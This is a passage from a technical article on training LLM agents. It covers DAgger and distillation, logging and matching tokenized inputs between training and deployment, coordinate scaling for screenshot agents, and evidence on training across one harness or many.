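| Fine-tuning on successful teacher trajectories | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger, with turns mixed | 27.3 | 29.8 |

DAgger beat ordinary fine-tuning by 4.4 points for the smaller student and 6.4 for the larger. The standard error of each difference is just under 3 points, so the gain is fairly clear for the larger student but less so for the smaller. DAgger's leads over on-policy distillation, 3.9 and 3.6 points, are each a little over one standard error. The methods ranked in the same order for both students, which makes the ranking somewhat more credible.

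Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's token probabilities were from the teacher's on histories the student produced. With ordinary fine-tuning, this divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126. With DAgger, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. History shift would produce the later rise, since the student kept learning from the teacher's histories while its behaviour on its own histories got worse.

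### Scoring the agent's own attempts

In on-policy distillation, the student makes the whole attempt and the teacher only scores it. For each token xₜ that the student writes after context cₜ, the score is

sₜ = log π_teacher(xₜ | cₜ) − log π_student(xₜ | cₜ).

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the score is about +0.6 and the token becomes more likely. The student gets this feedback on every token, in histories it reached itself.

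On-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their closed models. The teacher also has to score the same tokens that the student wrote. A weak student may fail so early that the teacher mostly scores attempts that can no longer succeed. After about 3,000 training samples, Li and colleagues' smaller student solved 13 of 100 benchmark tasks with on-policy distillation and 20 with DAgger. In DAgger, the teacher took some of the turns, which had kept more of the attempts from going wrong.

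RL also trains the agent on its own histories and needs no teacher. Its feedback is much sparser, because a coding agent usually earns a single reward when the tests run at the end. Many RL methods compare several attempts at the same task, so the agent learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails. This may be one reason RL added half a point or less in the table. But Li and colleagues trained the RL models on just 293 tasks and the others on 2,338, so the table isn't a fair comparison of RL with the other methods. Mehta and colleagues show that RL can achieve much more, with a coding model that improved on all six benchmarks they tried.

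One advantage of RL is that it can teach an agent to look for information that the expert already had. Suppose the agent in the box problem could peek inside a box for a small penalty. The expert never needs to peek, so no recording shows it, and an expert correcting the agent would simply name the right box. An agent trained by RL gets more reward if it peeks before choosing, so it can learn to peek once it has tried it. The same applies to a coding agent that has to search for a file the original developer already knew about.

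## How can a team make training and deployment build the same input?

A team can remove most format mismatch through engineering alone, but reducing history shift requires different training data. Zinkevich recommends logging a model's features (its input values) at serving time and using the logs for both checks and training. A team that can't log everything should log a small fraction to check whether training and serving agree. YouTube's home page switched to logging features at serving time, and Zinkevich reports significant quality improvements and simpler code but gives no figures.

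For an agent, the equivalent procedure has five steps.

1. Record the exact input at the last point before the model reads it. If the team hosts the model, this means the token IDs, plus any images after resizing. A log made earlier in the chain can't show what later steps changed.
2. Store the chat template, tool schema, harness version and sampling settings with each trajectory. The first three let the team rebuild the input later. Sampling settings, such as how much randomness the server allows, affect which actions the agent takes and therefore which histories it produces.
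3. Build training examples with the code that serves the model. Two programs written to the same specification can still disagree about a space.
4. Compute the loss mask from that same rendering, because a mask made for different tokens may mark the wrong ones.
5. Test that the inputs match before training, and again whenever the template, tokenizer, harness or server changes.

Storage rarely limits logging. The 40-call task described earlier has 820,000 tokens across all its calls, which take up about 3.3 megabytes at four bytes per token. Privacy may limit logging more, since the inputs can contain users' code and messages. With a commercial model, the customer can log only the request, for example by intercepting the harness's traffic.

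### Why a log of messages isn't enough

Many harnesses save parsed messages instead of the rendered input. These logs are easier to read and can supply training data for several models, but the conversion may change the conversation. Nous Research's *Trajectory Format* documents how the company's Hermes Agent saves conversations as training data.

| Part of the conversation | During the task | In the saved trajectory |
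|---|---|---|
| System message | The one the agent received | A new one, generated when the file is saved |
| Reasoning | In the provider's own field, or between tags that the prompt requested | Between one standard pair of thinking tags |
| Turn without reasoning | No reasoning | An empty thinking block |
| Arguments of a tool call | A string of JSON | Parsed and written out again, or `{}` if parsing fails |
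| Several tool results in a row | Separate messages | One combined turn |
| Tool result that looks like JSON | Text | A parsed JSON object |

The last change could affect a coding agent that prints a settings file starting with a brace, then replaces a line in it using a tool that requires the old text to match exactly. Parsing the file's contents discards the original indentation, so the training example would show the agent copying spaces that its input doesn't contain.

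These conversions put recordings from different models into one consistent format. A model trained on the converted recordings will receive matching inputs in deployment if its harness uses the same system message, empty thinking blocks and tool format. But a team can't confirm this from the log, because it doesn't contain the input that any model received. Its standard fields also omit the harness version and sampling settings.

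A log of rendered input, by contrast, suits only one model. A team that trains its own model on a stronger model's recorded attempts needs those histories in its own model's format. It should therefore log both the messages, to build new training examples, and the rendered tokens, to check those examples. The message log should include the raw text of model outputs and tool results, before any parser changes it.

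### One renderer for both

Zinkevich recommends sharing code between training and serving, and warns that using two programming languages makes this almost impossible. A harness written in TypeScript can't easily share functions with training code in Python, but both can send their messages to the same rendering service.

Netflix found a mismatch between its training and serving code. *Scaling LLM Post-Training at Netflix* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) explains that the training framework originally called low-level tokenization libraries directly for more control, while the servers ran vLLM, which uses Hugging Face's AutoTokenizer by default. Small differences in how the two sides cleaned up text, handled special tokens or applied chat templates could produce different token boundaries without causing an error. The team says such problems appear later as "inexplicable quality regressions". Netflix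 made both sides use AutoTokenizer and added a thin layer for what only training needs, such as padding. The post gives no measurements of how the mismatch affected quality.

Netflix's extra layer also helps with the loss mask. A chat template doesn't indicate which parts of the string the model should learn to write. Some frameworks, including Axolotl, get around this by tokenizing the pieces separately, which is why their tokens differ from a server's. Netflix instead marks the model's own output in the rendering, so one rendering can provide both the tokens and the mask.

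If a team computes the mask from a rendering that differs from the training sequence, a single extra token can shift the mask. For example, if the rendering has an extra newline near the start, every later mask value applies one token too late. The model then gets no training on the first token of each action, and it learns to write whatever token follows the action.

### Comparing the tokens

To test for a mismatch, a team needs to be able to rebuild training inputs on demand. Almeida, writing for the bank Nubank about training-serving skew, says this requires a log of the features used in every live call and a program that can generate the training data for any chosen dates. An agent team can similarly run the messages from a logged call through the training renderer and look for the first token that differs from the log.

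In hamel.dev's example, the training sequence is [6504, 13, 32001], but the server's is [6504, 32001], without token 13, the newline. Both programs start from the same string, so a team would have to compare the tokens to see the difference at the second position.

A duplicated start token is a different kind of error, in which the template writes the token and the tokenizer adds it again. The following table shows what each test would find if only one of the two pipelines had the error.

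| Test | Missing newline | Duplicated start token |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the strings before tokenization | Misses it | Misses it |
| Find the first token that differs | Catches it | Catches it |
| Compare only the special tokens | Misses it | Catches it |
| Compare only the decoded text between special tokens | Catches it | Misses it |
| Compare the probabilities of logged actions | Shows how much it affects them | Shows how much it affects them |
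| Run a few tasks | Catches it only if the effect is large | Catches it only if the effect is large |

After the first-difference test fails, it still helps to compare special tokens and text separately. A missing token shifts everything after it, so a position-by-position comparison reports hundreds of differences. Splitting both sequences at their special tokens, as the comparator in Miles does, lets the team compare one message at a time. A difference in the special tokens suggests a problem with the template or message roles. If only the text differs, a likelier cause is that software has parsed and rewritten it.

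Engineers can also miss a mismatch if they decode tokens one at a time. In hamel.dev's Llama 2 example, the mismatched tokens 518 and 29961 both appear as an opening bracket when decoded individually, and only decoding the whole sequence reveals an extra space in one of them. hamel.dev recommends decoding the input immediately before the model reads it, but comparing the token IDs is more reliable because it doesn't depend on someone noticing a space.

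All of these tests compare how two pipelines render the same messages, so they can pass even when an earlier step has dropped a message from both. Teams also need to check that the stored messages are complete.

### Measuring whether a difference matters

A token comparison shows that two inputs differ, but not whether the difference affects the agent. To estimate the effect, a team can take an action of N tokens and have the model score it after each version of the input:

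d = (1/N) Σₜ [log p(aₜ | x_train, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) − log p(aₜ | x_deploy, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)].

A positive d means the action is less likely with the deployment input. The team should look at the largest difference as well as the average, because the average can hide a large change in one important token. If the probability of the right tool name falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the difference for that token is about 0.41, but the average over a 20-token call in which nothing else changes is only about 0.02.

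The source of the actions also affects the result. Actions from the deployed model will on average be more likely with the deployment input, whichever format is better, because the model produced them from that input. Recorded expert actions held out of training avoid this bias.

Some differences in probability are only numerical noise, which can arise within one server as well as between training and inference engines. According to vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, a server may use different kernels, the low-level routines that do the calculations, for large and small batches. The team should therefore score both inputs with the same software and batch size. Scoring one input several times at different batch sizes shows how large a difference noise alone can cause.

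Netflix uses a related test when it rewrites a model's code for speed. The new version's output scores must match those of Hugging Face's version on random inputs, within a small tolerance. This test can find errors in the model's calculations, but it can't detect a mistake in the chat template if the random inputs bypass the template.

### Testing what happens to the model's actions

The harness can mishandle the model's output even when training and deployment inputs are identical. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a web agent built on code supplied to every team in a competition. The supplied prompt included an instruction to end text with a newline to submit it, but the harness never pressed Enter. Comparing inputs would not have revealed this problem, which affected 79 of 356 typing actions (22 percent).

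A team can test a parser on logged outputs without running new tasks. In 15 of 305 attempts, Han's model added chat-template markers to its actions, and the harness typed them into search boxes as ordinary text. Each reply went back into the history, so the markers kept recurring. Han changed the parser to remove the markers and replayed 7,705 logged steps. The new parser changed all 551 affected steps and none of the other 7,154.

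The last test is to run a few complete tasks in the deployment harness. At least one should be long enough to trigger compaction, and another should include a failed tool call. It's also worth resuming an old session, because the Claude Code bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A handful of tasks can expose unreadable calls or an endless loop, but they are too few to measure a drop of a few percentage points.

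### Agents that read screens

With an agent that reads screenshots, the team also has to match image sizes and coordinates. Many models give positions on a grid from 0 to 1000 instead of in pixels. *OS-Wizard* (2026) uses this convention to train agents for specialised desktop software. For a screen of width W and height H, its harness converts the model's output (x, y) to the pixel

(⌊xW/1000⌋, ⌊yH/1000⌋),

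where the brackets mean rounding down. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, (500, 500) therefore means pixel (960, 540), the centre. A harness that reads the numbers as pixels clicks at (500, 500), which is 460 pixels too far left and 40 too high.

Coordinate conventions can change even within one model family. *MedSPOT* (2026), a test of agents on medical software, treats Qwen2.5-VL's output coordinates as pixels and Qwen3-VL's as positions on a 0 to 1000 grid. A team that replaces one model with the other has to change the coordinate conversion in both its training data and its harness.

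Other arguments need the same care as coordinates. OS-Wizard's scroll action has an argument called `pixels`, but the harness passes the number on as a scroll amount without converting it from pixels. Another action, `hscroll`, does the same thing as ordinary scrolling. A model trained on these recordings could scroll by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction in a harness where these names are accurate.

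A coordinate mismatch made Han's web agent click in the wrong places. Its harness sent 1920 by 1080 pixel screenshots and treated the model's answers as coordinates at that size, but the model's API first shrank each image to about 1440 by 810. Every click therefore landed at three quarters of its intended coordinates. Of 1,312 clicks in the first full run, none fell to the right of x = 1440 or below y = 810.

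Han confirmed the cause with a test image containing six markers at known positions. The harness now shrinks each screenshot itself before sending it and multiplies the model's coordinates by 4/3. On a real page, the new version came within 5 pixels of three targets that the old version had missed by 122 to 189 pixels. It succeeded on 20 of 24 tasks, up from 8, including all 8 that had succeeded before. The share of tasks that ran out of steps fell from 67 to 4 percent.

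The new version included other changes, so the coordinate fix may not explain the whole gain. Han attributes most of the gain to the fix, because misplaced clicks had kept tasks going until they hit the step limit. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not been fine-tuned for this harness. The competition's code had been written for a different model, UI-TARS, and its assumption about images no longer held, which caused the error.

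A quick test can easily miss this kind of scaling error. If clicks land at three quarters of their intended coordinates, a click meant for (40, 40) lands at (30, 30), which may still be on the right button, but a click meant for (1600, 900) lands at (1200, 675). Test markers should cover the whole screen, including the bottom right corner.

### Finding out how an API resizes images

Commercial APIs often resize images without any notice to the caller. In *GUI-Primitives*, Jahin and Parvez (2026) found this with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of clicking targets in professional software, they had to rescale 1,297 of Claude Sonnet's 1,581 answers and about 1,500 of GPT-5's.

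In one case, GPT-5 output the coordinates (662, 541) for a target between 1774 and 2113 horizontally and between 1586 and 1618 vertically. The screenshot was 3840 by 2160 pixels. Jahin and Parvez inferred that the API had shrunk its longer side to 1,024 pixels. But correcting for that by multiplying the coordinates by 3.75 puts the click at about (2483, 2029), well outside the target. A factor of about 2.95 would put it inside. GPT-5 may have predicted the wrong position, so a single answer isn't enough to work out how an API resizes images.

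Like Han, they shrink each image to a known size, record the scaling factor, and use it to convert the answers back. To check OpenAI's models, they also resend the shrunken image and confirm that it needs no further correction.

In *GUI-Lens*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the image size limits of several services by sending increasingly large square images until the number of image tokens stopped rising. The limit for DeepSeek-V4.1 was 1.81 million pixels, which is less than the 2.07 million in a 1920 by 1080 screenshot. For GPT-6.1-Sol it was 30.72 million. Limits can also depend on the provider. The limit for MiniMax-M3 was 4.07 million pixels through MiniMax's own API and 4.22 million through another service.

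If the harness sends only part of the screen, the conversion has to include its position too. Fu and colleagues use

x = x₀ + u(x₁ − x₀)/w,

where the part sent runs from x₀ to x₁ on the original screen, w is its width in the image the model receives, and u is the model's answer in pixels. The vertical formula is the same. To prepare training data from recorded clicks, a team has to apply the reverse conversion.

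### Does the image size itself matter?

A model may work less well at another image size even when the coordinates are correct. *UI-R1* (2025) trained and tested a model with two limits on image size, 3.2 and 12.8 million pixels, and rescaled the coordinates each time. Average accuracy was 82.2 and 83.4 percent when the training and testing limits matched, and 82.3 and 82.5 percent when they didn't, so the mismatch made little difference. But a 1920 by 1080 screenshot is below both limits, so changing the limit may have left many of the images unaltered.

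*Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (2025) makes the more pessimistic claim that models trained at particular resolutions generally fail on other screen sizes. Its method, which adds explicit position references to the model's input, raised accuracy from 31.1 to 37.2 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro, whose screens have a higher resolution than those used in training.

A small change to the screenshot can move a predicted click a long way. *MVP* (2025) added a 28-pixel border to ScreenSpot-Pro images, and the clicks predicted by the specialised model GTA1-7B moved by 193 pixels on average. The model was right 49.8 percent of the time with a single image, while at least one of its two predictions, with and without the border, was right 57.5 percent of the time.

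*ScaleTrack* (2025) points out that relative coordinates, such as those on the 0 to 1000 grid, stay the same when an image changes size but keeps its proportions. Padding still changes them. If a harness makes a 1920 by 1080 screenshot square by adding a bar at the bottom, the centre of the screen moves from (500, 500) to about (500, 281). Training and deployment therefore need the same cropping and padding as well as the same grid.

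### When the exact input is lost

Old logs often lack the system prompt, the template or the harness version. This matters less for training a new model than for explaining why an old one failed. A new model needs histories in the format it will see in deployment, and the current renderer can produce these from complete messages. Rendering can't restore missing content, such as the rest of a shortened tool result or arguments that became `{}`. The team can leave out the affected trajectories or, if the damage comes late in a task, keep only the steps before it.

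Recordings of commercial models may lack the models' reasoning because some providers return only a summary or an encrypted version. If the team trains on these recordings and then deploys its model with reasoning switched on, the histories in the model's input will differ from those in its training data. The team could deploy the model without reasoning, or use another model to write reasoning for the recorded actions. But reasoning written afterwards may not match what led to the action, and it may rely on information from later in the task. Adding an empty thinking block makes the format consistent but doesn't supply the missing reasoning. Hermes Agent's batch tool discards recordings that have no reasoning in any turn.

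Changed tools cause a similar problem. If only a tool's name has changed, the team can replace the old name throughout the recording. If the tool now returns different information, the recorded results are out of date, and rendering them in the new format would hide this. Zinkevich suggests taking regular snapshots of data that changes slowly, but acknowledges that this doesn't fully solve the problem. An agent team can save the tools along with the harness version. Otherwise, it needs to run the tasks again with the current tools.

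### Matching formats aren't equally good

A model can perform poorly even when training and deployment inputs match exactly, because some formats suit it better than others. Researchers demonstrated this in a 2024 experiment that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to play chess, training a separate model for each prompt and testing it with that same prompt. Some prompts presented the game so far as a single block of moves, while others split it into alternating user and assistant messages, with one move per message.

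Before fine-tuning, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5 percent with the best prompt to just over 25 percent with the worst, excluding prompts that often produced something other than a chess move. Fine-tuning removed most of the differences between wordings of the single-block prompt, but models trained on alternating messages still made more illegal moves than those trained on a single block. The difference in the quality of their legal moves was less clear. Without any fine-tuning, a related model that continues text instead of chatting made illegal moves less than 0.3 percent of the time, a lower rate than any of the fine-tuned chat models.

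This may be because chess games on the web usually appear as a block of moves, and using the same layout gives the model better access to what it learned in pretraining. The experiment covers one game and one old model, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for current agents.

Newer models can still be sensitive to format when they haven't been fine-tuned for a particular one. Fu and colleagues asked models to click 100 targets using four coordinate formats. GPT-6-Luna hit 82 when it answered in pixels but only 3 when it put the coordinates in a tool call. DeepSeek-V4.1 hit none in pixels and 22 with a tool call. GPT-6.1-Sol hit between 91 and 96 in every format.

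Fine-tuning may narrow such gaps, as it did for the wording of the chess prompts. A team choosing a format should therefore train a small model on each candidate format and test each model in the format it was trained on. Testing one fine-tuned model in several formats would mostly measure the mismatch between its training format and the test formats.

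## Should an agent be trained in one harness or in many?

A team that knows which harness its agent will run in can train it on exactly the inputs that harness produces. The agent will then be familiar with the layout when it is deployed, but it may perform worse if the software changes. The team can instead train the agent across many formats, so that it has to read its tool list and instructions rather than rely on habit. This uses some of the training on interfaces the agent may never encounter, and may leave it less practised in the one it will run in.

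The evidence so far is mixed. Peng and colleagues' coding models scored less than half as high when they were trained in a different harness from the one used in testing, which favours training in the deployment harness. But Lin and colleagues' Sokoban agent learned to handle unseen action names once the names varied during training, and this supports training in many harnesses.

### Adding information after training

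Kim and colleagues tested whether a team can train an agent in a simple harness and improve the harness later. They wrote three harnesses for the household game ALFWorld, each giving the agent a different amount of information.

| Harness | Tool descriptions | Added at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | One line per tool | Nothing |
| Middle | One line per tool | Names of the tools that would work now |
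| Rich | Conditions for using each tool and its role in a task | Names of the tools that would work now, and the object the agent is carrying |

The experiments used two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and two RL algorithms. GRPO compares whole attempts at the same task. GiGPO also compares individual steps taken from the same situation in different attempts. Each model trained for 500 steps on 3,553 tasks and then attempted 274 others. The scores are percentages of tasks completed.

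| Model and algorithm | Sparse throughout | Trained in sparse, tested in rich | Rich throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 56.0 | 59.6 | 69.7 |
| 3B, GiGPO | 65.6 | 67.6 | 82.1 |
| 7B, GRPO | 55.6 | 55.4 | 77.9 |
| 7B, GiGPO | 81.0 | 82.2 | 86.9 |

With GRPO, the 7B model scored 22.5 points lower when it was given the rich harness only after training than when it was trained in that harness. For the middle harness, the gap was 20.7 points. The other models and algorithms had gaps between 3.4 and 14.5 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that a team should design the harness first and treat it as part of the training recipe.

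The 7B model trained with GRPO scored 55.6 in the sparse harness it was trained in and 55.4 in the rich one, so the unfamiliar format did almost no harm. The gap arises because the model didn't benefit from the rich harness's extra information. Before any training, the same model scored 21.6 points higher with that information, 29.0 compared with 7.4 in the sparse harness. Training in the sparse harness may have taught it to act without using such information, or the information may mostly help with tasks the trained model could already do.

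Tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp account for nearly 10 points of the 22.5-point gap. After GRPO training in the sparse harness, the 7B model completed none of these 31 tasks, even when run in the rich harness. The model trained in the rich harness completed 86 percent of them.

Further training can recover some of the loss. Kim and colleagues took the 3B model trained with GiGPO in the sparse harness and continued training it in a richer one, using 20 percent of the original budget. Its score rose from 69.3 to 71.5 in the middle harness and from 67.6 to 75.9 in the rich one. That closed about a sixth of the gap in the middle harness and more than half of it in the rich one. The experiment has no control that continued training in the sparse harness with the same extra budget, so part of the gain may come from training longer.

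### When the tools change

The same study tested the trained agents with its two altered tool schemas, one with every tool renamed and one with the 13 tools regrouped into five. The 7B model scored as follows when the test harness gave as much help as the training harness.

| Training | Original tools | Renamed | Regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, sparse harness | 7.4 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| GRPO, sparse | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 |
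| GRPO, middle | 76.2 | 78.2 | 63.6 |
| GRPO, rich | 77.9 | 74.8 | 53.0 |
| GiGPO, sparse | 81.0 | 74.9 | 33.2 |
| GiGPO, middle | 83.0 | 83.0 | 37.8 |
| GiGPO, rich | 86.9 | 82.5 | 69.6 |

Renaming did little harm to the 7B model, although the 3B model trained with GRPO in the sparse harness fell from 56.0 to 19.7. Regrouping did far more harm. After GRPO training in the sparse harness, the 7B model's score on the regrouped tools fell from 13.5 to 2.7. A model could score well on the original tools and still fail this way. Models trained with GiGPO in the sparse and rich harnesses scored only 6 points apart on the original tools but 36 points apart on the regrouped ones.

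The failing agents made up new tool names, whereas the shopping agents had repeated the old name, `click`. To reach a countertop, the 7B model trained with GiGPO in the sparse harness wrote `GoTo("countertop 1")`. Elsewhere it wrote `GoToLocation` and `GoToDiningTable`. None of these tools existed in either version. The model seems to have learned that each kind of action has its own short verb, and it made up suitable verbs when the tool list no longer worked that way. Of its calls, 81 percent had an invalid format, compared with about 4 percent for the model trained in the rich harness. However, about a third of the rich-harness model's valid calls were for actions that were impossible at that moment.

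More information didn't always make an agent more robust. With GRPO, the model trained in the middle harness scored 63.6 on regrouped tools, compared with 53.0 for the one trained in the rich harness. With GiGPO, the rich harness did better, and three quarters of the middle-harness model's calls were invalid even though its input listed the names of usable tools at every step. Kim and colleagues averaged three seeds per configuration, apparently only at evaluation, so separate training runs could differ by more than the error bars indicate. But they found a similar pattern on WebShop, where a GiGPO agent trained in a sparse harness fell from 54.7 to 33.5 when its tools changed.

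The study can't settle whether to train in one harness or many, because it never trains a model on more than one set of tools and its harnesses differ in content as well as form. ALFWorld's simulator works out which tools will succeed, which a harness for real software usually can't do. To isolate the effect of format, researchers could give two harnesses identical information in different layouts, train a model in each and test both models in both. The study does show that an agent may fail to use information that its harness adds after training.

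### Varying the format

Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes a more direct test of variety, in which the developers varied the number of tool templates in the training data but kept the amount of data and the training settings the same. The templates differed in how they defined tools, wrote calls and wrapped results, and their formats included JSON, XML, Python-style calls, TypeScript-style interfaces and plain descriptions. The model scored higher on SWE-bench Verified as the number of templates increased.

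The developers attribute the improvement to the model learning to use tools in any format instead of memorising one. That fits the argument about `click`, since a habit tied to one format no longer predicts the training examples well. But the evidence is indirect, because SWE-bench measures software repair, not the ability to handle unseen formats. The model might also repair code better because some templates suit code better. In JSON, quotation marks and line breaks must be escaped, which clutters long code, and the developers designed an XML-style format to avoid this.

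Data from many harnesses also contains more bad examples, with many kinds of malformed calls. The developers found that checking every call against its own format's rules was particularly effective. During RL, they also penalised the tokens of any invalid call.

MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* (2025) reports that the developers of M2 at first expected that training on more tools would be enough for the model to generalise. They started with a Python interpreter, a search engine and a browser, then added more, and benchmark scores rose. But performance fell sharply when they moved the model to another harness. They concluded that they also had to vary the system prompt, the user's request, the environment (such as files and code) and the tool results.

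*The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that several stronger models produced the trajectories for office work and web research in deliberately altered harnesses. Each spreadsheet task ran in more than one harness, and slide tasks used more than one software library. For building applications, a stronger model received detailed expert advice in its system prompt, but the training examples left out some of that advice so that M2 would learn to follow it without being told.

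Little published evidence supports this approach. MiniMax says M2 exceeded expectations in obscure harnesses, but gives no scores or comparison with a model trained without the variations. The later report adds only that the company's RL system has worked with hundreds of harnesses and thousands of call formats. This shows that the software can run them, but doesn't show how much the model learned from them.

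A shared trajectory format makes this kind of data easier to produce. Converting recordings from six harnesses directly into the formats of four others takes 24 converters, while going through a common format takes ten. Xiaomi uses a common format, which *MiMo-V2.6* calls a unified trajectory representation, to train on rollouts from several harnesses together. But converting to a common format can lose details, as it does in Hermes Agent's saved conversations.

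### What a template can't vary

Nex-N1 is the clearest example of varied training falling short, because its scores still dropped steeply in some harnesses. Context limits and parsers can explain some such failures, but there is also a basic limit to what reformatting can teach.

A new template changes f in x = f(h) but leaves the history h the same. Suppose an agent fixed a bug by opening a file in an editor tool, replacing one line and running the tests. A team can write that trajectory in JSON, XML and Python style, and all three versions will contain the same edit followed by the same tests. In a harness that offers only a shell, the agent would have to change the line with a command, read a different kind of output and perhaps recover from a quoting error. No template can produce those steps from the original recording, so the team has to run the task again in the shell-only harness.

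*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* divides a harness into five components that can vary and provides two alternatives to the plain version of each.

| Component | Plain version | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Direct instructions | The same rules inside a product description, or inside a story with roles |
| Tools | Original names | Related names or meaningless ones, in both cases with extra tools that do nothing |
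| Tool results | Raw output | Output surrounded by details of the server, or by tags giving the exit code and running time |
| History | Kept in full | Summarised except for the last five turns, or the last three with the summary in a separate file |
| Workflow | Free | A plan first, or a plan first and a progress check every three steps |

Tool templates cover tool names, calls, and some of the wrapping around results. They don't cover the differences in the last two rows, which change the histories themselves. Seeing its tools in seven formats gives an agent no practice at working from a summary.

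### How many harnesses are enough?

Five components with three versions each make 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. The researchers trained on 18 of them, chosen so that for any two components, every pairing of their versions appeared equally often. Two components have nine such pairings, so the number of harnesses had to be a multiple of nine. It also had to be at least 1 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 11, by a standard result in experimental design, so 18 was the smallest possible number.

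They then compared this with training only in the plain harness, using the same algorithm and budget. The scores below are for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a benchmark of general office and file tasks.

| Test harness | Untrained | Trained in the plain harness | Trained in 18 harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harness | not reported | 59.8 | 59.6 |
| 18 new combinations | 34.8 | 48.1 | 58.6 |
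| Claude Code | 37.6 | 46.0 | 49.6 |

Variety made almost no difference in the plain harness, where the two models were 0.2 points apart. It added 10.5 points in the new combinations, but training had included every prompt, tool format and workflow in them separately. Claude Code is a harder test because it isn't built from these components, and the advantage shrank to 3.6 points there.

The benefit of training in many harnesses also depends on which single harness it is compared with. Averaged over three benchmarks in Claude Code, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 28.6 after training in the plain harness and 37.2 after training in 18. Training in just one demanding harness, which had planning and frequent summaries and differed from the plain version in all five components, gave most of that benefit, with a score of 36.1. In the new combinations, the 18 harnesses kept a clearer lead, at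 40.9 against 35.8.

With a fixed amount of training, more variety isn't always better. Training on all 243 harnesses gave worse results than training on the chosen 18, even though the 243 included every combination used in the test. Training lasted 300 steps with 16 tasks each, or 4,800 pairings of a task with a harness. That is about 267 pairings per harness with 18 harnesses but only about 20 with 243, which may be too few to learn a harness's conventions.

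Much of the gain came from the first few harnesses. On the office and file benchmark, training the smaller model in three harnesses instead of one added 11.4 points in the new combinations and 4.8 in Claude Code. Going from three to 18 added another 4.0 and 1.6 points. The choice of harnesses also mattered. When the 18 were picked at random, the model scored 4.9 points lower than with the balanced set in the new combinations and 2.6 lower in Claude Code.

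GPT-5.4 rated trajectories from both kinds of training. The ratings improved most for tracking progress, following the required workflow and recovering from errors, none of which templates cover. They improved less for reading tool results. The ratings were not blind to the harness each agent used, so they are weaker evidence than the task scores, but they fit the idea that an agent has to adapt to more than format.

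There may also be better ways to use several harnesses than training on a mixture of them. *Harness-S* runs a model in related harnesses to bring out abilities it doesn't show in the original harness, then trains it to use those abilities in the original. In Claude Code and OpenClaw, this worked better than RL on a fixed mixture of harnesses. Variety also doesn't always help. Le and colleagues trained a weak coding model by RL in four harnesses and found almost no gain in a fifth.

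### Reinforcement learning in the production harness

Several developers now run RL inside the harness that users will have. Yu and colleagues do this with a proxy that sits between an unmodified harness and the model. Like DCAS, the proxy records each request with its reply, but Yu and colleagues use these records as training data for RL.

A production harness is harder to control than a training loop. Codex has no setting that limits the number of turns, and harnesses count turns differently, so Yu and colleagues stop each rollout after a fixed time. They also discard attempts that end in a crash or timeout, because the model might otherwise lose reward for good actions that came before a network fault. This rule probably also removes some of the longest attempts, so the agent may get too little practice with long histories.

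One study compared a model trained in one production harness with a model trained in several, using the same tasks and recipe. Both models went through supervised fine-tuning and then RL, and were tested on ClawEval, a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks.

| Training harnesses | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

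(The paper gives identical scores for a model that also trained in a simple agent loop, so the last row may involve four harnesses.)

Training in ZeroClaw alone helped a little in OpenClaw and Codex. Adding those two harnesses to the training raised scores by a further 6.2 points in OpenClaw and 15.7 in Codex. Yu and colleagues credit the greater diversity of tools and workflows, but the model had also practised in the harnesses used for the test. ZeroClaw is the fairer test of diversity because both models trained in it. The difference there is 2.5 points, or about four tasks, which could be chance, but there is no sign that training in several harnesses made the agent worse in ZeroClaw.

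Scores still depended on the harness when the model was trained and tested in the same one. Even after training in OpenClaw, the model scored less than half as much there as in ZeroClaw. This may be partly because OpenClaw and Codex don't easily accept new tools, so the agent had to read descriptions of the benchmark's tools in separate files.

Whether to train in a production harness or in varied artificial ones depends on where the agent will run. In the study of 243 harnesses, researchers also trained both Qwen3 models by RL in OpenClaw and tested them in Claude Code. The smaller model averaged 33.4 over three benchmarks and the larger one 36.3, compared with 37.2 and 41.2 after training in the 18 artificial harnesses. So training in a real harness was not in itself better preparation for a different real harness. The comparison covers only Claude Code, so a team deploying in OpenClaw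 can't learn from it how well the models trained there perform there.

Some developers combine the two approaches. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes coding models whose supervised fine-tuning included 1.3 billion tokens of trajectories from other harnesses, among them OpenHands, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent. The developers kept each harness's own sub-agents, summaries, planning and reminders in the trajectories. They then ran RL in the harness the model would use in deployment. They report that the variety improved generalisation in internal tests, but give no figures.

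In MiniMax's RL system, the training software manages the history for some harnesses and can reconstruct every input. The system also accepts closed harnesses, where the software has access only to the requests that reach the model, as a proxy would. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports consistent improvements with closed harnesses but doesn't compare the two kinds.

Xiaomi trained its models with RL across a mixture of harnesses. During training, the larger model's score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6 and the smaller one's from 48.7 to 65.7. *MiMo-V2.6* attributes better generalisation to variation in harnesses and tasks, but the run also used very large batches and a more detailed grading method, so we can't tell from the scores how much the harnesses contributed. Xiaomi has also released a small harness with parts that researchers can combine, which is easier to vary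 in a controlled way than a production harness.

### Choosing for a known or unknown target

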